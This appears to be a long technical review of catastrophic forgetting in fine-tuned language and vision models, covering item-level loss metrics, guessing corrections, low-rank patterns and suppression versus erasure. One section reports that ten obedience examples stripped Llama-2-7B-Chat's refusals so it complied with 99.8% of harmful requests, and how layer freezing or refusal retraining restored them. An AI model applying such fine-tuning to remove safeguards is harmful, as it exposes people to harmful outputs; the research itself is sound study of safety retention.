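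Haque (2025), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared 12 language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on four tasks (SST-2, MRPC, CoLA and MNLI). Phi-3.5-mini had the lowest forgetting score, 0.02, and Qwen2.5-14B the highest, 0.935. These scores appear to be totals across tasks rather than averages, because the matching learning scores reach 1.12 and accuracy cannot rise by more than 1 on a single task. Qwen2.5-14B could therefore have lost nearly all its accuracy on one task or about 23 points on each of the four.

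Haque plots individual results only for SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify reviews as positive or negative. Qwen2.5-7B reached the highest accuracy on that task, and Haque names Orca-2-7B as the model that forgot it least, even though Phi-3.5-mini had the lowest total forgetting. The model that best retains one task may therefore not be the best overall, but the paper would need to report results for the other three tasks to show how much each model forgot on each one.

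Haque concludes that larger models learn more and forget more. But Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have the same size and nearly the same architecture, had forgetting scores of 0.39 and 0.59. Differences in pretraining, or chance variation between runs, can evidently change the score by 0.20, which is as large as many of the gaps between different architectures in the same comparison.

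## Losses counted item by item, in controlled fine-tuning and in released models

The losses so far are differences between test scores, but a score can stay the same while the model gets different questions right. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after training, it may have kept the same 700, or it may have lost 100 of them and gained 100 others. Only a question-by-question comparison shows which happened.

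### Forgetting and gain on single items

Item-level forgetting, F, is the share of test items that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it. Item-level gain, G, is the share that changed from wrong to right. The score after training equals the score before it, minus F, plus G. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) points out that F therefore cannot be calculated from the two scores alone. They only set limits on it. If both scores are 70%, for example, F could be anything from 0 to 30%.

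The measure comes from work on replacing a model with a newer one. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the same formula and calls the result the negative flip rate. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) instead divides by the number of items the old model got right. For the 100 lost answers in the example, the first formula gives 10% and the second gives 14.3%.

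Even without forgetting, one model can miss questions that another got right. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) fine-tuned several language models separately on the GLUE tests and counted the questions each got wrong that BERT-base had got right. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, switching to the larger BERT lost about eight times as many answers as the net gain in accuracy. Retraining BERT-base with a different random seed also lost a noticeable number, and switching to a different architecture, ALBERT, lost more. None of these models had been trained on top of another, so an item count needs a baseline that shows how many answers change by chance. The problem is worst when the scores are close. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that updates to released language models lost more answers when they brought smaller improvements.

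### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some lost answers were only ever lucky guesses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. A random pick is right once for every k − 1 times it is wrong, so a model with accuracy a got this share of the items right by luck:

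x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

An item counts as lost by chance if the model guessed it correctly before training and got it wrong afterwards. If the two events are independent, the expected share of such items is

F_chance = [(1 − a_before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a_after)

and corrected forgetting is F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative.

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no item goes from wrong to right, raw forgetting is 10%. Before training the model got 20% of the items wrong, so it must have guessed about 6.7% correctly. Afterwards it got 30% wrong. The chance loss is 6.7% × 30% = 2%, which leaves a corrected loss of 8%. Harmon and colleagues print "about 6%" for this example, as they did in the 2025 version of the paper, but their formula gives 8%.

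By the same reasoning, a model that scores 80% can answer 73.3% of the questions without guessing, and that is the most it can forget. A corrected loss of 8 percentage points is therefore about 11% of what it could answer before.

The formulas for chance gains and chance losses give the same value, here 2%. A fall from 80% to 70% with no gains would therefore be slightly odd. If the model had lost 12% of the items and gained 2%, the scores would be the same, but the corrected loss would be 10% and the corrected gain zero.

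More seriously, the correction can subtract too little. It multiplies the share of lucky guesses by the overall error rate after training, but the model probably still has to guess on the questions it guessed before. On four-option questions, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, both before and after training, scores 70% each time. By chance alone, 40% × ¼ × ¾ = 7.5% of its answers change from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 10% × 30% = 3%, leaving 4.5% as apparent forgetting even though the model forgot nothing.

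Real models probably repeat many of their guesses, which makes this error smaller. Harmon and colleagues suspect that extra training hardly changed one released model, INTELLECT-2, yet they measured a corrected loss of 1.3% and a gain of 1.4%, which gives a rough idea of the error's size. The general pattern of losses stayed the same when they counted only the items on which two runs of the same model agreed. Even so, a corrected loss of two or three percent is weak evidence that a model forgot anything.

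### The same documents after 85 different tasks

To test whether a model forgets the same items whatever it learns next, researchers need to train copies of it on many different tasks. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned the open models OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on 85 tasks, including question answering, summarisation and paraphrasing. They started from the original model for each task instead of training on the tasks in sequence. They then measured how much the log perplexity (the average loss per token) had risen on each of 141,876 documents from the pretraining data. The result is a table of about 12 million entries, with one row per task and one column per document.

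They asked how simply a formula could reproduce this table. The simplest candidate gives each task i a strength α(i) and each document j a vulnerability β(j), and predicts every entry as their product:

z(i,j) ≈ α(i) × β(j)

This is a rank-1 approximation. It replaces 12 million entries with about 142,000 numbers, and it ranks documents from most to least damaged in the same order for every task. A rank-3 approximation sums three such products, so it can also represent documents that are damaged after some tasks but not others. The fit, R², is the share of the table's variation that the approximation reproduces.

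For the OLMo models, rank 1 reproduced more than 50% of the variation and rank 3 more than 69%. Much of the damage therefore fell on the same documents regardless of the task. The later terms captured exceptions to this pattern. In OLMo-7B, for instance, Stack Overflow pages were forgotten less than usual after summarisation tasks and more than usual after certain paraphrasing tasks.

A good rank-1 fit does not mean that forgetting is concentrated. Here are two invented tables, each with two tasks and four documents:

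| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal vulnerability, task A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Equal vulnerability, task B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unequal vulnerability, task A | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Unequal vulnerability, task B | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A rank-1 approximation fits both tables perfectly, and the average losses are equal. But the losses are spread evenly in the first table, while a single document accounts for 85% of them in the second. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) found that one to six patterns accounted for 50% to 90% of forgetting, but a pattern can cover many items or few, so this finding doesn't show how evenly the losses were spread across items.

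Jin and Ren report the average and standard deviation of the entries but do not measure concentration. These two figures are enough to calculate the effective number of damaged entries, using the formula applied earlier to tasks. The last column of the table gives this number as a share of all entries, so 100% would mean that all losses are equal.

| Model | Average rise in log perplexity | Entries with no improvement | Rank-3 fit, 19 tasks | Effective share of entries |
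|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.156 | 99% | above 0.88 | 46% |
| MPT-7B | 0.092 | 98% | above 0.88 | 53% |
| OLMo-7B | 0.080 | 96% | about 0.75 | 62% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.0045 | 82% | about 0.65 | 21% |

Forgetting in OLMo-7B was spread out, with fine-tuning making nearly every document slightly harder to predict and raising perplexity by about 8% on average. Part of the unevenness behind the 62% comes from differences between tasks, so the losses from a single task were typically at least that even. OLMo2-7B forgot far less, and less evenly. Its 21% is only a rough figure because almost a fifth of its entries were improvements.

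Newer model families needed a higher rank for the same fit. Jin and Ren suggest that models with broader knowledge forget in more complicated ways, and tested the idea on small networks that had learned to read handwritten digits at angles from 0° to 90°. A rank-1 fit reproduced more than 80% of the variation in a network's losses when it then learned an angle outside that range, but only about 50% when the new angle fell within it.

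Noise may also contribute. When losses are as small as OLMo2's, random variation makes up more of the table, and no simple formula can reproduce that variation. But noise does not explain why the fit was lower for OLMo-7B than for OLMo-1B, even though OLMo-7B forgot more. The families also differ in their pretraining data, and Jin and Ren tested each family on its own corpus.

The training settings mattered as much as the model family. In OLMo-7B, the rank-3 fit rose from 0.75 to 0.96 when the learning rate was raised from 0.000002 to 0.000005, and from 0.75 to 0.93 with LoRA. If these settings vary in a comparison of architectures, researchers could easily mistake their effect for an effect of the architecture.

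### Predicting which items suffer

If a task damages the documents that resemble it, similarity should predict the losses. It hardly did. Jin and Ren compared the 85 tasks with the documents in six ways:

| Measure | Rank correlation with losses, OLMo-1B | Rank correlation with losses, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words (TF-IDF) | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| OLMo-1B's own representations | 0.02 | 0.06 |
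| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Sentence embeddings (OpenAI) | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Document's gradient and change in weights | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Document's gradient and task's gradient | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Losses after a different task | 0.41 | 0.37 |

Both gradient measures stayed below 0.1, and the best text measure reached only 0.22. The losses after another randomly chosen task were a much better predictor. The theory of small updates predicts that, near a minimum, curvature causes most of the damage, which would help explain why the gradient measures did poorly.

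Kaplan and colleagues did find a clear effect of similarity in their experiment with invented place names, where only similarity varied. Jin and Ren's documents range from source code to novels and differ in many other ways, so general differences in how easily they are forgotten may hide the effect of similarity.

Jin and Ren fine-tuned OLMo-7B on instructions with good answers, then on the same instructions with the answers shuffled. In both cases, the documents' losses correlated at 0.59 with their average losses from the 85 tasks. Part of a document's vulnerability therefore seems to be independent of what the model learns.

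This regularity can help in choosing which documents to replay. After fine-tuning on a new task, Jin and Ren measured the loss on just 30 documents and estimated it for the rest from the pattern of earlier tasks. Replaying the documents with the highest predicted losses reduced forgetting more than replaying random ones, and the difference was statistically significant in most of their settings.

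Benchmark scores gave a different picture of where the losses fall. They tested OLMo-7B on eight standard benchmarks after fine-tuning it on tasks from Dolly, a set of instructions. Accuracy fell on only two of them, by 4.5 points on the science questions of SciQ and 1.4 on ARC-Easy, and rose on the other six. For the instruction-tuned version of the model, they averaged the results of four separate fine-tunes:

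| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 39.9 | 21.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 18.2 | 17.2 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 37.7 | 36.8 |
| Multi-step reasoning (MuSR) | 38.3 | 40.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 26.4 | 28.0 |

Instruction following accounts for 91% of the points lost. Replaying the predicted documents barely helped, leaving the score at 21.1. The same kind of training can therefore raise perplexity slightly on almost every document, while most of the drop in test scores comes from one behaviour. A small rise in perplexity seldom makes a right answer wrong, but a change in how the model usually responds can make it fail many test items at once.

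### Do two architectures forget the same items?

Jin and Ren tested each model family on different documents, so their tables cannot show whether two architectures forget the same ones. Daga and Ramu (2026) made that comparison with images in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*. They fine-tuned a convolutional network, ResNet-18, and a vision transformer, DeiT-Small, on two collections. One has 2,064 retinal scans covering seven diagnoses, and the other has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

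Daga and Ramu trained each network on a single collection of images, all of which stayed in use throughout, rather than on a sequence of tasks. After each pass through the data, they checked which training images the network classified correctly. They counted an image as forgotten if the network had classified it correctly after one pass and got it wrong after the next. They summarised each image's record as a decay constant, which is zero for an image the network never forgot.

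They then trained each network ten times on the same images with different random seeds and compared the resulting rankings of the images by fragility.

| Images | Two runs of ResNet-18 | Two runs of DeiT-Small | One run of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Birds | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The figures are rank correlations. In both collections, the rankings of images by fragility were more similar between two runs of the same network than between runs of two different networks.

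ResNet-18 trained for longer and so had more chances to forget an image, but the gap between the last column and the lower of the other two hardly changed when Daga and Ramu cut every run to the same length. Architecture is therefore the most likely explanation for the retinal scans. The cause is less clear for the birds, because the two networks also used different batch sizes.

The low agreement between the networks is partly due to noise, since even two runs of one network agree only moderately. The usual correction, which divides the correlation between networks by the geometric mean of the correlations within them, gives about 0.59 for the scans and 0.48 for the birds. These rough estimates suggest that fragility depends on both the image and the network.

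The two networks' most fragile images overlapped more than they would by chance. Of the tenth of retinal scans that were hardest for one network to retain, about 45% were also in the other network's hardest tenth, compared with 10% expected for two random selections. For bird images, the overlap was about 25%.

The networks agreed more about whole classes than about individual images. Retinal vein occlusion was the hardest class for both to retain. After learning those scans, ResNet-18 never forgot 34% of them and DeiT-Small never forgot 42%. The networks' rankings of the seven diagnoses by average decay constant correlate at 0.89. This is consistent with the item-level result, because averaging removes much of the noise in single images. It also means that comparing class averages could miss a real difference between architectures.

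Rare classes were not generally more likely to be forgotten. The smallest, retinal artery occlusion, had 19 training images, and the networks never forgot roughly 90% of them. But training sampled rare diagnoses more often to balance the classes, which may have protected them. Among the bird classes, which were already balanced, size did not predict forgetting either.

The decay constant is a crude measure of fragility. Fewer than 1% of the images followed the pattern it assumes, in which a network learns an image and then loses it for good. Between 55% and 77% were never forgotten, and almost all the others were forgotten and relearned. A forgotten image had a 47% to 70% chance of being classified correctly again after the next pass. This temporary forgetting is much milder than the loss of an old task whose examples are no longer in the training data, and architectures that differ in one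 kind of forgetting might not differ in the other.

Item-level comparisons can also go wrong when items are mismatched across runs. In the first version of the study, Daga and Ramu matched images by their position in the training set, although each seed had shuffled and divided the images differently. The correlations were near zero, so they concluded that forgetting was not reproducible. Matching the images by file name reversed that conclusion.

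### What released models lost

Developers rarely publish the full details of their training, but outsiders can test released models from before and after a training stage. Harmon and colleagues did this for nearly 30 pairs of models, using about 100 tests grouped into nine main categories. In some pairs the later model had further pretraining on code or mathematics, in others instruction tuning, and in others training on worked reasoning.

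After correction for guessing, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose only from 54.5% to 55.1% with instruction tuning, but this average hid larger changes on individual items. The model went from right to wrong on 10.8% of the items and from wrong to right on 11.4%.

The next table gives corrected forgetting for five models, as a percentage of all items in each category. The last row shows the result of the effective-number formula for the nine categories, where a value of 9 would mean equal losses in all of them.

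| Category | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Nemotron code reasoning 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of training | Pretraining on code | Pretraining on mathematics | Instruction tuning | Instruction tuning | Reasoning about code |
| Common sense | 9.0 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 22.1 |
| Culture | 10.9 | 17.8 | 16.5 | 25.3 | 21.8 |
| Logic | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 10.9 | 14.3 |
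| Knowledge | 6.0 | 9.8 | 15.0 | 20.6 | 11.9 |
| Language | 8.4 | 11.3 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 21.2 |
| Liberal arts | 7.0 | 20.0 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 19.4 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 7.4 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| Mathematics, written answers | 7.1 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 11.4 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 14.4 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 18.2 |
| All tests | 7.6 | 12.9 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 17.7 |
| Effective number of categories | 8.7 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 8.6 |

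Further pretraining on code caused small losses in every category, and further pretraining on mathematics caused larger losses in nearly every category. Losses from instruction tuning were more concentrated, with culture and knowledge together accounting for 43% of the summed losses in Qwen and 48% in Llama, compared with 22% if losses were spread evenly across categories. Training on reasoning about code caused losses in many categories, including mathematics.

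In Qwen models, overall forgetting from instruction tuning fell from 8.5% at three billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion. But the losses became more uneven, with the share in culture and knowledge rising from 26% to 47%.

The names of the two worst categories only loosely describe their tests. "Culture" consists of two tests, one on sports and one on recommending films. "Knowledge" includes general trivia and global facts, but also counting objects and understanding short stories. Harmon and colleagues grouped the tests partly by how similarly models forgot them, which makes the differences between categories look sharper than they would in groups chosen beforehand.

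The peaks may be partly due to how the models were prompted. Base models received a few solved examples with each question to show them the format, while instruction-tuned models received only instructions. When a pair consists of a base model and an instruction-tuned model, a lost answer may be due to the missing examples rather than the training.

The s1.1 models provide a check on the effect of prompts, because they and their predecessors are both instruction-tuned and so got the same kind of prompt. Culture was still the worst category at all three sizes, with losses of 7.5% to 12.1%, but losses in knowledge were below average, at 2.3% to 5.7%. The high losses in culture therefore look fairly robust, while the high losses in knowledge in the other models may be largely due to the prompts.

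Format affects the other results too. The code-reasoning models sometimes did not answer with a letter when the options were numbers, or put the answer inside a program. Harmon and colleagues used a second language model to find the answers in these responses, which corrected some outliers but did not change the general pattern. They note that a model may still contain the knowledge behind a lost answer but fail to express it, which only tests of recoverability can settle.

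### Why these comparisons cannot identify causes

Two released models usually differ in many ways at once: the model they started from, the amount and breadth of the data, the learning rate, and the training method. Holding the starting model fixed removes one of these differences. Four of the reasoning models in the survey began as Qwen2.5 7B Instruct:

| Model | Forgetting | Gain | Least and most damaged category | Size of weight change |
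|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 7B | 7.7% | 9.1% | 5.7% to 12.1% | 0.6% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4.6% to 18.1% | 1.8% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4% | 9.7% | 1.7% to 16.4% | about 20% |
| Nemotron code reasoning 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% | 11.4% to 22.1% | not reported |

These models share the same architecture and pretraining, yet forgetting varies among them by a factor of more than two. Further training alone can therefore produce differences in forgetting as large as those between many architectures.

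The last column gives the length of the weight change as a share of the length of the starting weights. OpenThinker3's weights moved about ten times as far as OpenThinker's, yet it forgot less. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's weights moved by 87%, but it lost only 7.6% of the items. The length of the weight change therefore predicts forgetting poorly, which fits the theory that the direction of an update also matters.

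Harmon and colleagues think the breadth of the data matters most. Models trained only on code or mathematics generally forgot more than those trained on a mixture, while supervised fine-tuning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning. Small datasets caused little forgetting, and among large datasets, size showed no clear effect. Their explanation is plausible because training on broad data rehearses more of what a model has already learned. But the models trained on narrow data also came from different developers and used different settings, so the survey cannot separate the effect of breadth from the effects of those differences.

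*CapTrack* comes closer to a controlled comparison because it trained several model families in the same ways on legal material. Under instruction fine-tuning, Llama lost up to 29.4% of its performance in other languages, while Gemma was largely unaffected. But Gemma lost 18.5% on a measure of how fully the models answered, compared with 14.1% for Llama and 0.9% for Qwen. No family was the most stable overall, and each had its own weak points. The design still cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of pretraining.

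### Why released models seem to forget less

Harmon and colleagues contrast their results with the severe forgetting that laboratory studies report, but part of the contrast comes from their labels. They call the forgetting in Luo and colleagues' study "high" because MMLU scores fell by about 10 points, while they call a loss of 10% to 20% of the items in their own results "moderate".

The losses still differ when measured relative to each model's initial knowledge. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the two larger models fell to chance on MMLU. Through instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 7B lost about 14% of its initial knowledge and Llama 3.1 8B lost about 20%.

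Several differences could account for this. Laboratory experiments typically train a model on one narrow task after another, without replay, to provoke forgetting. They often test tasks that the model learned only recently, whereas the survey tests knowledge from a long pretraining. Developers can mix general material into the training data and check broad benchmarks during training. They are also unlikely to release a version that has plainly deteriorated, so a survey of released models misses the worst failures.

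Released models can still forget a lot, however. OpenMath2, a mathematics model built on Llama 3.1 8B, lost 28.8% of all items, more than half of those its predecessor had answered correctly. Its score fell most on culture, but it lost at least 17% of the items in every other multiple-choice category, including mathematics.

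## Tests of whether forgotten abilities are erased or only inaccessible

A model that answers wrongly after further training may have lost the knowledge it needs, or may still have it but not use it. The difference affects where losses appear to fall. For example, a model trained on code may habitually answer with programs, as some did in the survey by Harmon and colleagues. Its scores will then drop on tests that require a letter and hold up on tests that accept a program, so the loss will look concentrated in multiple-choice subjects even if the model has forgotten none of them.

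A forgotten ability is erased if the weights no longer contain the information it needs, and suppressed if the information is still there but the model does not use it. Researchers use four kinds of test to distinguish the two, and each can give misleading results.

| Test | What the researcher does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | Grades the replies by another rule, or asks for a simpler form of answer | Leaving out replies that are hard to grade may leave out hard questions |
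| Changed prompt | Asks for the ability in another way | A prompt can fail although the information survives |
| Linear probe | Trains a simple classifier to read the information from the network's hidden activations | The information can be present without the model using it |
| Brief relearning | Retrains the model on a little old material and measures what returns | The retraining may teach the ability anew |

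### Losses that depend on the scoring

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) used LoRA to teach four mixture-of-experts models to reason in Greek. Twelve fine-tuned versions all seemed to have lost some commonsense ability, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again but requested only a letter as the answer, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points. Both differences could be sampling error with so few questions, so the retest removes the evidence of a loss but doesn't establish a gain.

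Gpt-OSS-20B had a larger problem. Every prompt asked for the final answer on its own line, but after fine-tuning, 70% of the model's replies to Greek questions lacked that line, so the scorer had to search the rest of the reply for an answer.

| Subject | Score before | Score after | Replies without the answer line, after | Score on replies with the line, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90.7% | 74.6% | 34.9% | 92.2% |
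| Commonsense | 63.2% | 53.7% | 83.5% | 60.2% |
| Logic | 32.2% | 25.2% | 77.4% | 36.5% |

Mathematics lost the most points, but the model scored as well as before when it wrote the answer line, so the loss was mostly due to formatting. The commonsense result is less clear because only a sixth of the replies included the line, and those may have been for easier questions. On logic questions, which have three possible answers, the original model already scored at chance.

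Adding 2% of examples that show how to close with an answer line cut the share of replies missing that line from 70% to 26%. It also raised the model's average on nine general Greek tests to 58.0%, after fine-tuning had lowered it from 61.2% to 53.9%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the recovered part of the loss was also a format problem. But these tests compare the probabilities of fixed options and involve no written reply, so a missing answer line cannot have caused the drop directly. Chance may also have contributed. Retraining one Qwen model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, gave scores from 68.7% to 76.4% on a Greek reasoning test.

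The remaining 3.2-point loss is an average of larger changes in both directions. Scores fell on seven of the nine Greek tests, by 3.4 to 10.1 points, and rose on two commonsense tests, by 4.2 and 9.2. The largest loss was on the Greek version of MMLU, and scores on the English version also fell in all four released models, by 1.3 to 9.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's closer scoring does not explain these losses of general knowledge, though they write that almost nothing was really forgotten.

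Scoring errors can also hide a loss. An early version of one scorer took the last option mentioned in a reply as the answer. This penalised models that discussed the wrong options after answering, and it gave one fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points.

A Qwen model trained to reason only in Greek seemed to have lost the ability to reason in English, but changing the prompt showed that it still could. It never reasoned in English in the 1,000 cases where it was told to do so about a question in Greek, but it did 99.3% of the time when the questions were in English.

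### General skills that fell after a counting task

Habits a model learns from one task can lower its scores on unrelated tasks until training on another task changes those habits. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images, five skills in sequence: naming birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in photographs and telling the time from clocks. They also tracked its scores on eight general tests outside the training, such as questions about charts and documents.

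When they trained most of the model's weights, the general scores dropped sharply after the counting stage and partly recovered as the model learned to answer medical questions. Medical images are unlikely to have retaught it to read charts. To see what counting had changed, the researchers asked the model to caption ordinary pictures and measured the probability it assigned to number words. This probability rose during the counting stage, and its rank correlation with the losses in general scores was 0.84. Some captions turned into counts, such as "There are 2 photos in the photo".

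The damage depended on which weights they trained. The feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention layers, detect patterns and write a result into each token's representation. This strongly affects the choice of the next word. The table shows the changes, in points, after training on all five skills.

| Part of the language model trained | Average gain on each new skill, LLaVA-OneVision | General tests, LLaVA-OneVision | General tests, LLaVA-NeXT | General tests, Qwen2.5-VL |
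|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | +31.8 | −23.3 | −35.9 | −24.6 |
| Feed-forward layers | +31.1 | −15.7 | −16.3 | −10.9 |
| Feed-forward layers, except the weights that write the result | +30.5 | −2.1 | −8.7 | −4.6 |
| Attention weights | +24.9 | −0.6 | −7.7 | +0.6 |

In LLaVA-OneVision, freezing the weights that write the result prevented most of the forgetting and barely reduced how much the model learned. This fits the explanation that training on counting had biased the model's choice of words. The protection was weaker in LLaVA-NeXT, where even training only the attention weights lowered scores by 7.7 points.

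Despite the rebound, some of the lost ability may have been erased. When the whole language model was trained, LLaVA-OneVision still finished 23.3 points below its original general score. Erasure or habits from the later tasks could explain this gap.

### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge in place. They invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and a university. They trained a language model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about the same people (Task 0). Next they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people (Task 1).

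Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of the 62,500 training steps on Task 1. To test whether the knowledge was erased, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in Task 1, retrained them on half of the Task 0 people for one pass through the data, and tested them on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps still scored close to 100%, and copies from the end of Task 1 scored 96%. The initial collapse therefore erased almost none of what the model had learned in Task 0, and the rest of the training erased about 4%.

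The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as learning Task 0 had, which suggests that they undid the model's way of answering Task 0 questions. Later steps moved the weights in quite different directions, especially in the layers nearest the input, so the researchers froze those layers during Task 1. Without protection, the model ended with a score of 11.2% on Task 0. With the lowest seven layers frozen, and training stopped once the model had learned the new people, it scored 44.2%. Freezing prevented only part of the loss, since replaying a fifth of the old data gave a score of 76.9%.

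Freezing layers also helped with safety. After training on ten examples meant to make it absolutely obedient, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 99.8% of harmful requests, but with only 1.2% when its lowest six layers were frozen. Freezing was less useful when a model had to learn new facts. In a sequence of factual edits, freezing one layer after the first task raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing six layers throughout lowered it to 51%.

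### Does relearning reveal old knowledge or teach it again?

When an ability returns after retraining, the retraining may have taught it again. The biography experiment controls for this by testing the model on invented people who were not in the retraining data. One person's birthday gives no information about another's, so the retraining could restore only the model's ability to answer such questions, and the answers must already have been in the weights.

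The evidence on safety lacks such a control. After the ten obedience examples had reduced Llama-2's refusal of harmful requests from 100% to zero, Zheng and colleagues trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and refusal returned to about 99%. The test requests differed from those ten, but refusing is a single behaviour that a model could learn from few examples. The recovery would show that the old training had survived only if the same ten examples worked much less well on a comparable model that had never learned to refuse. The retrained model might also refuse everything, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado observed when they mixed refusals into training. The same objection applies to the quick recovery that Ung and colleagues found with 5% of the original safety data.

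Recovery without any old data avoids the objection altogether. In the experiment by Palit and colleagues, recall of one set of old facts collapsed and then partly returned while the model trained only on new people. The researchers explain the return by normalisation, a step in every transformer that rescales each internal representation to a fixed length. Suppose fine-tuning adds a shift of length s to the representations of all facts, and the part specific to one fact has length σ. If the two are perpendicular, the specific part's share of the length after rescaling is

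σ / √(s² + σ²)

This is 1 when there is no shift and 0.32 when the shift is three times as long as the specific part. At first, a larger shift helps the model with the new facts, whose specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once those parts point to the right answers, the shift interferes, and further training shrinks it, which makes the old facts readable again as a side effect.

Palit and colleagues tested whether old facts were erased or only inaccessible by subtracting the shared shift from the representations in a small transformer, which eliminated the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. The collapse was therefore mostly suppression. But in their simplified model of memory, subtracting the shift barely helped the other set of old facts, whose answers resembled those of the new facts. These were gradually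 erased, without a collapse, because the new facts had changed them individually.

### Fast suppression and slow erasure

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in the most detail, in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They used an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly what the model had to represent. Each sequence starts as one symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and after four levels there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six alternative rules at each level.

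A transformer with 12.6 million parameters learned this grammar in a million training steps. Luo and colleagues then deleted half of the rules and continued training, for up to ten million steps, on sequences that used only the other half. The model had no new rules to learn, and nothing penalised the deleted ones directly. The researchers measured two things throughout:

- how often the model used deleted rules in the sequences it generated
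- whether its hidden activations still treated a deleted rule as equivalent to the remaining rules for the same symbol

They checked the second measure with a linear probe, a classifier trained to identify a symbol from the model's activations. They trained it only on sequences with the remaining rules, then tested it on sequences with a deleted rule. The classifier could succeed only if the model still encoded both kinds of rule the same way.

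The model soon stopped generating deleted rules at all four levels, but its representations of them stayed almost unchanged and began to deteriorate only after orders of magnitude more training. In between, it could still interpret deleted rules in its input and use them to predict what came next. It did not start writing them again even when the researchers gave it the first half of a sequence that contained them, so a prompt's failure to elicit an ability is poor evidence that the ability has been erased.

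The time to suppression was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time to erasure was proportional to 1/η². Tripling the learning rate therefore brought suppression in a third of the time and erasure in a ninth. Luo and colleagues attribute suppression to a steady push on the weights in one direction, which moves them a distance proportional to ηt in t steps. They attribute erasure to accumulated noise from random variation between batches, which partly cancels out and so moves the weights only in proportion to η√t.

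Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers changed the loss to stop lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely, and the representations still decayed on the same schedule. In the other, a strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights preserved the representations without delaying suppression.

They also ran the relearning test with a proper comparison, a network that learned the full grammar from scratch. At the stage of fine-tuning between suppression and erasure, the fine-tuned model relearned the deleted rules at the upper three levels faster than the new network learned them. After the longest fine-tuning, it was faster only at the top level. But relearning had already begun to slow while the probe was still nearly perfect, because continued training kept making the deleted rules less probable. Slow relearning can therefore result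 from either deep suppression or erasure. This comparison comes from a single run.

To see whether real language behaves the same way, Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on text that mixed English and French, then continued with English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after about step 100. When they resumed bilingual training from step 100, French returned almost at once. When they resumed it from step 1,000 or later, the model took nearly as long to relearn French as a model that had never seen it. By the end of the English-only training, coherent French context also barely helped the model predict English. Together, these results are good evidence that the model's French was largely erased. They found consistent results for English after fine-tuning on French alone, and in a version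 that used Turkish instead of French.

Whether large models follow the same course is less certain. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use only certain conventions for indentation and text formatting. They found a similar separation in only some cases.

### Where in the network the change occurs

In earlier work on image networks, Ramasesh and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network on five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and then on the other five. The activations of layers near the input hardly changed during the second task, while those near the output changed considerably. Resetting the layers nearest the output to the weights they had after the first task restored much of the accuracy on that task. Resetting the same number of layers nearest the input helped less.

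The 2021 conference version of Ramasesh and colleagues' paper describes the result as "erasure" of the earlier task's representations. A reset cannot show erasure, because it restores the old weights whether or not the new ones still contained the information.

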